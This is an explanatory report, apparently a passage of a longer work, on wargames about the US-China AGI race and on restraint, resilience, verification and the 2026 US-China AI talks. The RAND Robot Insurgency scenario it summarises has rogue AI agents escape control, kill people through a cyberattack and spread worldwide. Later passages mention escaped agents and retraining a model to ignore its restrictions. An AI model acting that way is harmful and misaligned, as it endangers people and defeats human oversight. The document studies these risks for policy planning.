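Exercises can show which arguments people use under pressure, where they disagree and which institutions fail them. For example, RAND ran a scenario called *Societal Warfare* seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes a simulated Chinese campaign that exploited American anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to establish who was responsible in time to respond. They also found that state and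 local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies, a gap that a government can repair even if the scenario never happens.

Exercises can't show how likely a war is, because the designers decide that the crisis occurs. In an invented example, players order an attack in 30 per cent of sessions, and a similar crisis has a 5 per cent chance of arising in the next decade. If real leaders behaved exactly like the players, the chance of such an attack in that decade would be 1.5 per cent. No exercise could supply the 5 per cent figure. Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

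### The Day After AGI exercises

RAND runs a series of simulated crises called the Day After AGI exercises. By October 2025 it had held 52 sessions on nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They expect American policy to develop mostly in response to particular crises, because the effects of AGI could be very large but are hard to foresee.

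A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen participants usually play the president's senior national security officials, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. A specialist briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up and recommend a course of action to the president. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. Notetakers record what the group disagreed about and what it wished the government had ready.

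*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of one scenario. At the usual group size, the sessions would have had between 60 and 96 participants in total. RAND draws players for the series from government, research, technology and industry.

In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support. Participants must recommend a response to each.

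Participants first had to judge whether the technical claims were true. China's deadline might have been unrealistic, and the company had an obvious interest in exaggerating. Participants also debated what was holding American companies back. They often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give laboratories sensitive or even classified data.

Their advice on China depended on a few underlying judgements:

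| What the participant believed | What the participant favoured |
|---|---|
| AGI gives a first-mover advantage | a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing normal government procedures |
| Falling behind China is a greater threat than AI's dangers to humanity | slowing China's progress or speeding up America's |
| AI's dangers to humanity deserve more weight | giving up some of the lead to reach an understanding with China |

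Participants' views about the first-mover advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Many wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether such an advantage would last.

The other main consideration in participants' recommendations was how long they thought the government had to act, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions stress AI's ability to reach superhuman levels rapidly. Someone using such a definition would take the company's announcement to mean that only weeks or months remained. Two advisers could therefore disagree about whether to confront China because they defined AGI differently.

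The participants differed on much the same points as the formal models. They weighed the advantage of finishing first rather than second against the shared danger, and asked whether there was time to do anything except race. This suggests that the models include the considerations that matter to people who advise governments.

The RAND exercise does not show that belief in a first-mover advantage causes aggression. Participants who already distrusted China might have adopted the belief to support a policy they preferred anyway. RAND could test whether the belief causes aggression by telling half the groups that the first mover's lead would last six months and the other half that it would be permanent, and keeping everything else the same. The scenario also begins with China racing to AGI, which the public evidence of Chinese policy does not establish. Participants who might have questioned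 that premise in real life had to accept it.

### How attribution changed the response to China

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, run four times in 2025, shows how quickly policy towards China can reverse. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

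Before participants knew who was behind the attack, they wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. Fear of further attacks made them favour more aggressive responses.

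Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as securing military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But a government would still have to decide what to do about China. If it blamed the wrong culprit, it could retaliate against a country it needed as a partner.

### Breakwater

Two Moonshots is about how American advisers respond to a race. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when competitors in that race would attack each other with anything from cyberattacks to military force.

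RAND's researchers want to learn how players' beliefs about the course and timing of AI progress affect the risks they accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable over time. Burdette and Demelash raised similar questions about preventive attack. Researchers can explore these questions with a game in a way they can't with history, because they can set AGI one year away for one group of players and ten years away for another, then compare what the groups do.

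RAND published the paper in April 2026 after early plays of the game, and describes its findings as initial observations and hypotheses. They can suggest which triggers for escalation to examine in later games, but are too preliminary to establish what makes leaders attack or hold back. Breakwater's subject may also affect its results, because players in a game about attacking AI programmes will probably consider an attack sooner than a cabinet that is also dealing with inflation and an election.

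RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes an earlier, broader game in which players lead countries that must absorb AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. The broader scope gives players more reasons to avoid war but makes it harder to isolate the cause of any particular decision.

### Intelligence Rising

Researchers associated with Cambridge and Oxford developed another game, Intelligence Rising, mainly to teach people about the risks of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with eight to 12 players.

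Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years and works as follows:

1. Every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything from a treaty to a blockade, and divides its research effort among AI projects.
2. The teams commit themselves before they see what the others have chosen. They can keep some choices secret.
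3. The facilitator decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI and would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll partly determines whether it is safe.

The facilitators noticed several patterns:

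- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. A few games included the use of nuclear weapons.
- Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one team broke it.
- Facilitators almost always offered the team that was about to deploy the chance to delay. No team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns.
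- In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take its chip factories. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.
- Teams often stole each other's models or research secrets, and several often reached the final technology in the same turn.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the losing side attacked because it feared losing its independence. In some simulations, careful work on safety still ended in failure because a rival started a war to avoid living permanently under the winner's values. Making AI safer may therefore do little to calm a rival that mainly fears the government that controls the AI.

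They also observed that building up cyber capabilities was more destabilising than building up conventional forces. They suggest this may be because players could expand cyber capabilities in secret, whereas everyone could see a military build-up. Large differences in either kind of strength made a bad ending more likely.

Both Intelligence Rising and Two Moonshots link aggressive choices to the belief that the first state to build AGI could dominate the others. Two Moonshots participants discussed what a president should do, while Intelligence Rising players faced opponents who could lie to them, steal from them and strike back. But in Intelligence Rising, several teams often built AGI at about the same time, so players sometimes attacked to prevent a monopoly that might never have existed.

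### Small samples and similar players

Six sessions are too few to measure how often people choose an attack. If each group had a 30 per cent chance of choosing one, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance that none of the six would. Recruiting more people to each session wouldn't solve this, because participants influence one another, and one persuasive former official can change a whole group's recommendation. RAND has gathered larger samples, but on other subjects. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) used ten exercises with 119 participants, who responded to a simulated pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus.

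Intelligence Rising has more games but looser records. Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and the findings come from the recollections of three people who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. Phrases such as "quite a few games" therefore can't be read as rates.

The players also differ from the leaders they represent. Of the 50 participants in the Robot Insurgency sessions, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. In one session, 11 of the 12 participants were analysts, nine of them junior. Analysts can spot weak arguments and missing plans, but few have had to recommend a step that could start a war.

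Many players had probably also read the same arguments about AI. Five of the 43 Intelligence Rising games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI or were training to. Players who already know the theory of decisive strategic advantage may play as it predicts. The similar findings of the two exercises are therefore weaker confirmation than they would be if the players had been new to the subject.

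This bias makes it more striking that no team delayed an unsafe system at the end of the game, since people who worry about AI safety should be unusually willing to delay one. Players may have gone ahead partly because they wanted to see how the story ended and because a bad roll would not kill anyone in real life.

### Premises that produce the results

Some of Intelligence Rising's findings follow largely from its rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments usually reacted late is unsurprising. They also reported that nationalising a company was harder in the United States than in China, but their rules made American attempts pass extra tests. After teams signed an agreement, a facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply or defect. That question may have suggested cheating to players who had not considered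 it.

The attacks by losing teams are more informative, because the facilitator did not have to suggest them. But the victory conditions encouraged losing teams to attack, and they had one less reason for restraint because the session was about to end. In the repeated version of the RAND model, restraint breaks down if both states know which round is the last. Players in an afternoon game can tell when it is nearly over, and they won't have to live with the consequences. Real leaders might reason similarly if they believed that AGI would end the contest for good, but most would expect to keep facing their rival.

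### Who plays China

In Two Moonshots, participants read about a Chinese decision and advise an American president. Nobody plays China, so the exercise can't show whether an aggressive American response would make China back down, speed up or attack.

Intelligence Rising has a Chinese team, but its players are usually Western. Facilitators ran 21 of the games in Britain, seven in the United States, one in Singapore and none in China. Another eight were fully remote. Many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that those who were confident necessarily played them accurately. Even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

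These players generally portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and more consistent. The Chinese government and company teams usually worked together, although nobody had told them to. The real government and companies had different priorities in 2026, though they may work together in a crisis.

RAND has used the Day After method with senior officials outside the United States. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes sessions in which groups of 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. Their opponents were criminals using a government-backed AI model, so the sessions provide little evidence about rivalry with China.

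Former Chinese officials or specialists on Chinese politics could make the Chinese team more realistic, though the former officials might be guarded about how their government would decide. Even an inaccurate portrayal can be evidence of what the players believe about China. If American players consistently expect China to attack when it falls behind, American officials may expect the same in a real crisis and prepare to strike first, whatever Chinese leaders intend.

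## Restraint, resilience and agreements

In quite a few Intelligence Rising games, losing teams attacked because they feared living permanently under the winner's values. A government that wants to prevent such an attack can try to reduce the fear behind it. It can show restraint by giving rivals reason to believe it won't use AI to subjugate them. It can build resilience, so that it could survive a rival's breakthrough and has less reason to strike first. Or it can negotiate limits on both sides.

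These approaches require different amounts of trust. Restraint helps only if a frightened rival believes it is real. A resilient state can withstand misjudging its rival, so it doesn't need to believe the rival's promises. Agreements are in between, because inspections can replace some of the trust but not all of it.

### The fear of being trampled

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They define "trampling" as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. In their version of restraint, the United States would commit itself not to trample anyone, but it would keep its lead and would not have to slow down. Their reason is American self-interest, since a preventive war with a rival of similar strength would be extremely damaging even if the United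 States won.

A promise alone would do little to reassure rivals, because a government that planned to dominate them would make the same promise to avoid being attacked before it was ready. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. But Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

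As Delaney argued, it is hard to see what would hold a state to such a promise once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Even leaders who made the promise sincerely might want more as domination came within reach.

### Which signals would persuade a rival

Governments can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest distinguish four ways of doing this, and a version of their model with invented numbers shows how they differ. The leading state may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. A preventive war costs each side 20. Trampling the rival is worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and it costs the rival 100. If the leader leaves its rival alone, both get 0. The table shows what an aggressive leader gets after sending a signal that costs 10:

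| Signal | When the leader pays | Payoff from trampling | Payoff from restraint | Gain from trampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public pledge | only if it breaks its word | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Sunk cost, such as money spent at once | now, whatever it does later | 40 | −10 | 50 |
| Instalment cost, such as yearly upkeep | later, whatever it does | 40 | −10 | 50 |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | now, with a refund if it keeps its word | 40 | 0 | 40 |

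Sunk costs and instalment costs don't reduce the temptation to trample, and they don't show whether a leader is aggressive or restrained. An aggressive leader would accept costs of up to 70 to avoid a preventive war, because it expects to gain 50 later and would lose 20 in the war. A restrained leader would accept only up to 20, so any costs high enough to deter an aggressive leader would also deter a restrained one.

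Tying hands and paying a deposit reduce the temptation, but remove it only if the loss is at least 50. Reputation is unlikely to be worth that much. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and a country that dominated the world would have little need for other countries' trust.

A rival that is unsure about the danger is easier to dissuade from attacking. In the model, it waits if the chance of being trampled is below 20 per cent. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would use that advantage to trample China. The overall chance of being trampled is then 24 per cent, so they attack. If American measures lowered the last figure to 60 per cent, the overall chance would fall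 to 18 per cent and they would wait. A higher cost of war also discourages attack. If nuclear retaliation raised that cost to 60, China would wait unless the chance of being trampled was above 60 per cent.

Reassurance also doesn't have to last forever. A rival that expects to catch up in five years needs to feel safe only until then.

### Measures that might bind the United States

Patell and Guest suggest several steps that need no new technology:

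- AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave.
- The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force.
- The Pentagon could tell Congress more about secret weapons programmes that use AI.
- Congress could demand a greater say before the United States uses force first.

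Such measures have obvious loopholes. A war powers bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A devastating cyberattack by AI might involve no members of the armed forces and end within a week. Chinese officials would also probably give more weight to recent American conduct than to a sentence in a model specification. Five days after Patell and Guest published their paper, the United States and Israel began a war on Iran while talks were under way.

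Other proposals would constrain the United States more. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States abused its power. It could build "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, or install a mechanism that shuts down important military data centres if the country strikes first.

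The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a similar automatic penalty. If one party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of sanctions in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An automatic penalty may still depend on whether governments are willing to enforce it.

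An aggressive government with advanced AI could also get round these measures by building weapons without the locks or by taking its chips back by force. Patell and Guest call the measures speculative and doubt that the United States would accept them today.

### Whether restraint invites exploitation

The more tightly a measure binds a state, the more an enemy can exploit it. An enemy could fool an active shield into staying locked during an attack, or fake an American first strike to shut down the data centres. The country hosting the chips could invent a reason to keep them. Model specifications are much harder to exploit, because the United States would keep its lead and the rest of its weapons. But a rival might threaten war to get further concessions, such as a promise not to defend Taiwan. Patell and Guest leave open how to limit such demands.

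Mikhail Gorbachev's experience shows why some kinds of restraint are more persuasive than others. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to join it. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. This impressed Western governments more, because fewer tanks near the border would make a surprise attack harder whatever Soviet leaders intended.

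Withdrawn tanks take weeks to bring back, and satellites can see them moving. An AI developer would find it hard to show restraint in a comparable way, because its engineers can cheaply retrain a model to ignore its restrictions, and no outsider would see them do it.

### A promise not to attack

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, the opposite of MAIM's threats of sabotage. This would mainly reassure the leading state, which fears sabotage, while Patell and Guest want to reassure the state that is behind, which fears subjugation. The leader could therefore promise not to subjugate its rival in exchange for the rival's promise not to attack. Mazarr also wants the United States to avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that look like subjugation, and to work with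 China on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

He admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. He is still fairly optimistic, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Neither country would then face a single moment when it had to attack or submit. In the earlier model of preventive attack, a gradual shift in power like this didn't cause war.

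METR's finding that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed makes this forecast less certain, although progress can speed up without a sudden leap. If a leap did come, the state left behind would have its strongest reason yet to break its promise. Mazarr therefore relies more on resilience, supported by better intelligence about Chinese AI and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Chinese leaders could easily mistake the intelligence gathering for espionage and the investment for racing.

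### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

Nuclear planners say that a country can "ride out" an attack if it can absorb it and decide afterwards how to respond. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies this idea to AI. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

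An attacker could choose from many targets. In his 2025 chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power plants, transmission lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. A government could defend these actively, conceal or harden them, or keep duplicates, including in allied countries. Mazarr also proposes protecting society more broadly, through stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice at working without normal computer systems.

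An invented example shows how this reduces the incentive to strike first. Suppose a government expects to suffer 40 units of harm if it launches a preventive attack. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival will achieve a breakthrough and use it, which would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is therefore 60, so attacking looks better. If protection cuts the harm from the breakthrough to 30, the expected harm from waiting falls to 18, and the government no longer gains by attacking, even though the rival is no more trustworthy.

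Protection also deters the rival by denial, but Mueller points out that this works only if the attacker has something to lose by attacking. A hacker who risks nothing may keep trying even when success is very unlikely.

Resilience would not help leaders much if they believe their rival's AI could disarm them completely. Spare data centres can't replace a lost nuclear deterrent, so such leaders would do better to protect their nuclear forces first.

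The drawbacks of protection come early, whether or not anyone ever attacks. Protecting only some sites may achieve little, since an attacker can target the others. Companies own most of the American AI industry and may refuse to give up efficiency to guard against a danger they doubt. Extra security and duplication could also slow research. If they cut the pace of a two-year project by 10 per cent, it would take about 2.7 months longer, which is more than a third of the seven months by which American models have led Chinese ones on average. A government that expects the race to decide everything would find that delay hard to accept, but Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race is itself a serious danger to the United States.

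Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued for a similar shift in priorities in an October 2026 interview, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. He said the United States should focus more on protecting important systems and less on making models more powerful.

### Whether protection looks threatening

Mueller argues that most protective measures do little to help a country attack others. For example, a backup power supply can't be used as a weapon, and neither can a fix for a flaw in a hospital's software. He especially favors tools for identifying who carried out an attack, which would help a government avoid blaming the wrong country.

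But protection can alarm a rival that relies on being able to sabotage the leader's AI, as states would under MAIM. Mueller acknowledges that a state can't protect its AI industry as fully as possible and also leave it vulnerable to reassure others.

Defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons are more likely to cause alarm. AI that finds flaws in American networks can also find them in Chinese ones, and a missile shield could cause the same fears in Beijing that the Strategic Defense Initiative caused in Moscow. A government that wants resilience without alarming its rivals would therefore do better to start with backups, software repairs and tools for identifying attackers.

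### Why verification exposes secrets

An agreement could slow the race or make it safer, which resilience alone can't do. But each side would need to know that the other was complying, and inspections that reveal cheating can also reveal information a state has other reasons to keep secret. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's military sites from the air. Nikita Khrushchev rejected the idea as spying. He had good reason to prefer secrecy, because Soviet forces were weaker than many Americans believed.

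The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman examined this conflict between transparency and security in 2020. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply that analysis to AI. They think the conflict depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces.

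Suppose an agreement is worth 6 to each state before counting the secrets it gives up. Inspectors need two visits if military uses are easy to recognise and ten if they aren't. Each visit exposes secrets worth 0.5 if the technology stays within a few special sites, and 2 if it is everywhere. The secrets then cost each state:

| | Confined to special sites | Spread through the economy and armed forces |
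|---|---|---|
| Military uses easy to recognise | 1 | 4 |
| Military uses hard to recognise | 5 | 20 |

Arms control agreements fail only when the technology is both widespread and hard to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and place AI in it. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but inspecting an AI model's algorithms and training data may reveal secrets about both the country's armed forces and its most valuable companies. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA that would inspect the most capable models.

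Vaynman and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring special hardware, watermarks or safety procedures. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to important markets. Vaynman and Volpe point out that policy has separated similar technologies before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could tell them apart.

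This could make limits on particular weapons possible, but it would do less to reduce the pressure to race to AGI. A state that fears a rival's decisive strategic advantage fears the general model, which could design new weapons before anyone watermarked them. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at about the same time. If they do, each has less reason to fear that another will gain such an advantage.

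### What governments could check today

Patell and Guest explain that a rival would need to know whether the AI systems it is aware of are safe and whether there are others it isn't aware of. Neither question has a reliable answer today.

A government can test any model that a company releases. Outside evaluators can learn more if the company gives them internal access, as Anthropic did with METR. But a test can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a later version may behave differently. Hardware that could enforce limits on a model might still need several years of development.

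A government can locate a rival's large data centres with satellites and spies, but it can't easily tell whether the chips inside are running an existing model for customers or training a new one. To rule out a secret project, it would have to track most of the rival's advanced chips, including those the rival makes itself.

For now, governments can verify limits on the size of data centres more easily than limits on what AI can do. But if developers keep finding better algorithms, they will need fewer chips to build equally capable AI, and the size limits would have to become stricter every year.

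### Sharing knowledge in exchange for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for an agreement that could hold even with imperfect monitoring. In their model, a leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, which gives up a dangerous line of research in return. Because the leader has already tested the technology it shares, the laggard avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

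Paying the laggard to stop may not work because of a commitment problem: neither side can bind itself to keep the deal. Suppose the laggard is two years behind and could still race effectively at up to five years behind. If the leader makes yearly payments while the laggard pauses, the gap passes five years soon after the third payment. The leader then has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard can foresee this. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

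Sharing knowledge can solve this problem. If the leader shares enough to keep the gap at two years, the laggard can always start racing again. This gives the leader a lasting reason to honor the bargain, so the laggard doesn't have to trust the leader's good intentions.

The bargain between the leader and a laggard depends on how far apart they are. When the prize for coming first is large, a laggard very close to the leader may prefer to try to win. One that is very far behind poses too little threat to make the leader share anything.

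Stafford and Trager compare this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build such weapons, but only nine have done so. Civilian help is probably only one reason the rest have not, since many of them rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Such help can also aid a weapons program. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

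This risk is greater with AI, because a more efficient way to train a medical model would probably help to train a dangerous one too. The safest things to share may be methods for detecting and stopping AI agents that escape control, but a laggard may not value these enough to give up much in return.

American policy also leaves Washington little to bargain with. The United States restricts the chips China most wants, and Chinese companies already learn a great deal from American models through distillation without making any commitments in return. In exchange for a commitment, Washington would have to offer something better than what distillation already provides.

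China would also have to believe that American companies weren't hiding their best work. Stafford and Trager argue that a leader usually can't profit from a discovery while hiding it. That argument is less reassuring now that American companies often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them.

### Talks between the United States and China in 2026

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping discussed ways to collaborate on AI, according to KBC's *US and China discuss AI safety plan ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. Collaboration is a much smaller first goal than limiting AI development, and the summit's main results concerned trade.

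On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted relations between the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

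Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. The White House then announced that the two governments had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to The News International's *US, China agree on AI ‘communication channel’ after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, not only AI far more capable than people.

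Progress after that was slow. In early October Bessent was still planning to propose the details of the notification system, and on 10 November he again described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said the dialogue would also cover assessing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them.

The United States and China need a channel for communicating after an attack by AI agents. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise showed that the United States might not know whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner after such an attack. A quick call from Beijing denying responsibility could help, but only if American officials believed it, and a government that had ordered the attack would make the same denial. Chinese officials would therefore need to send evidence, such as records of how the AI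 agents had spread.

Governments may also hesitate to report their own accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until detectors in Sweden picked up the radiation two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents likely to affect others. Other countries might not be able to detect an escaped AI in the same way, and reporting it would reveal both a failure and something about how the system worked. Bessent thinks Chinese officials have become more worried because they hadn't realised how powerful their freely downloadable models were. If he is right, they have more reason to report accidents, though doing so would also be more embarrassing.

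### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he described a narrower commitment, under which neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

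The agreement extends the November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Compliance would be very hard to verify. An inspector might see an officer at a control desk, but couldn't tell whether that officer ever questioned the computer's advice. An armed force could also change its software in wartime to remove the officer.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology "may be too super". This was a clear change, since he had argued that regulation would help China win. But he did not say what the guardrails would require or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

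The two countries kept competing throughout these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The promise about military decisions could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it wouldn't stop either country from using a decisive strategic advantage, because a human could still order its use.
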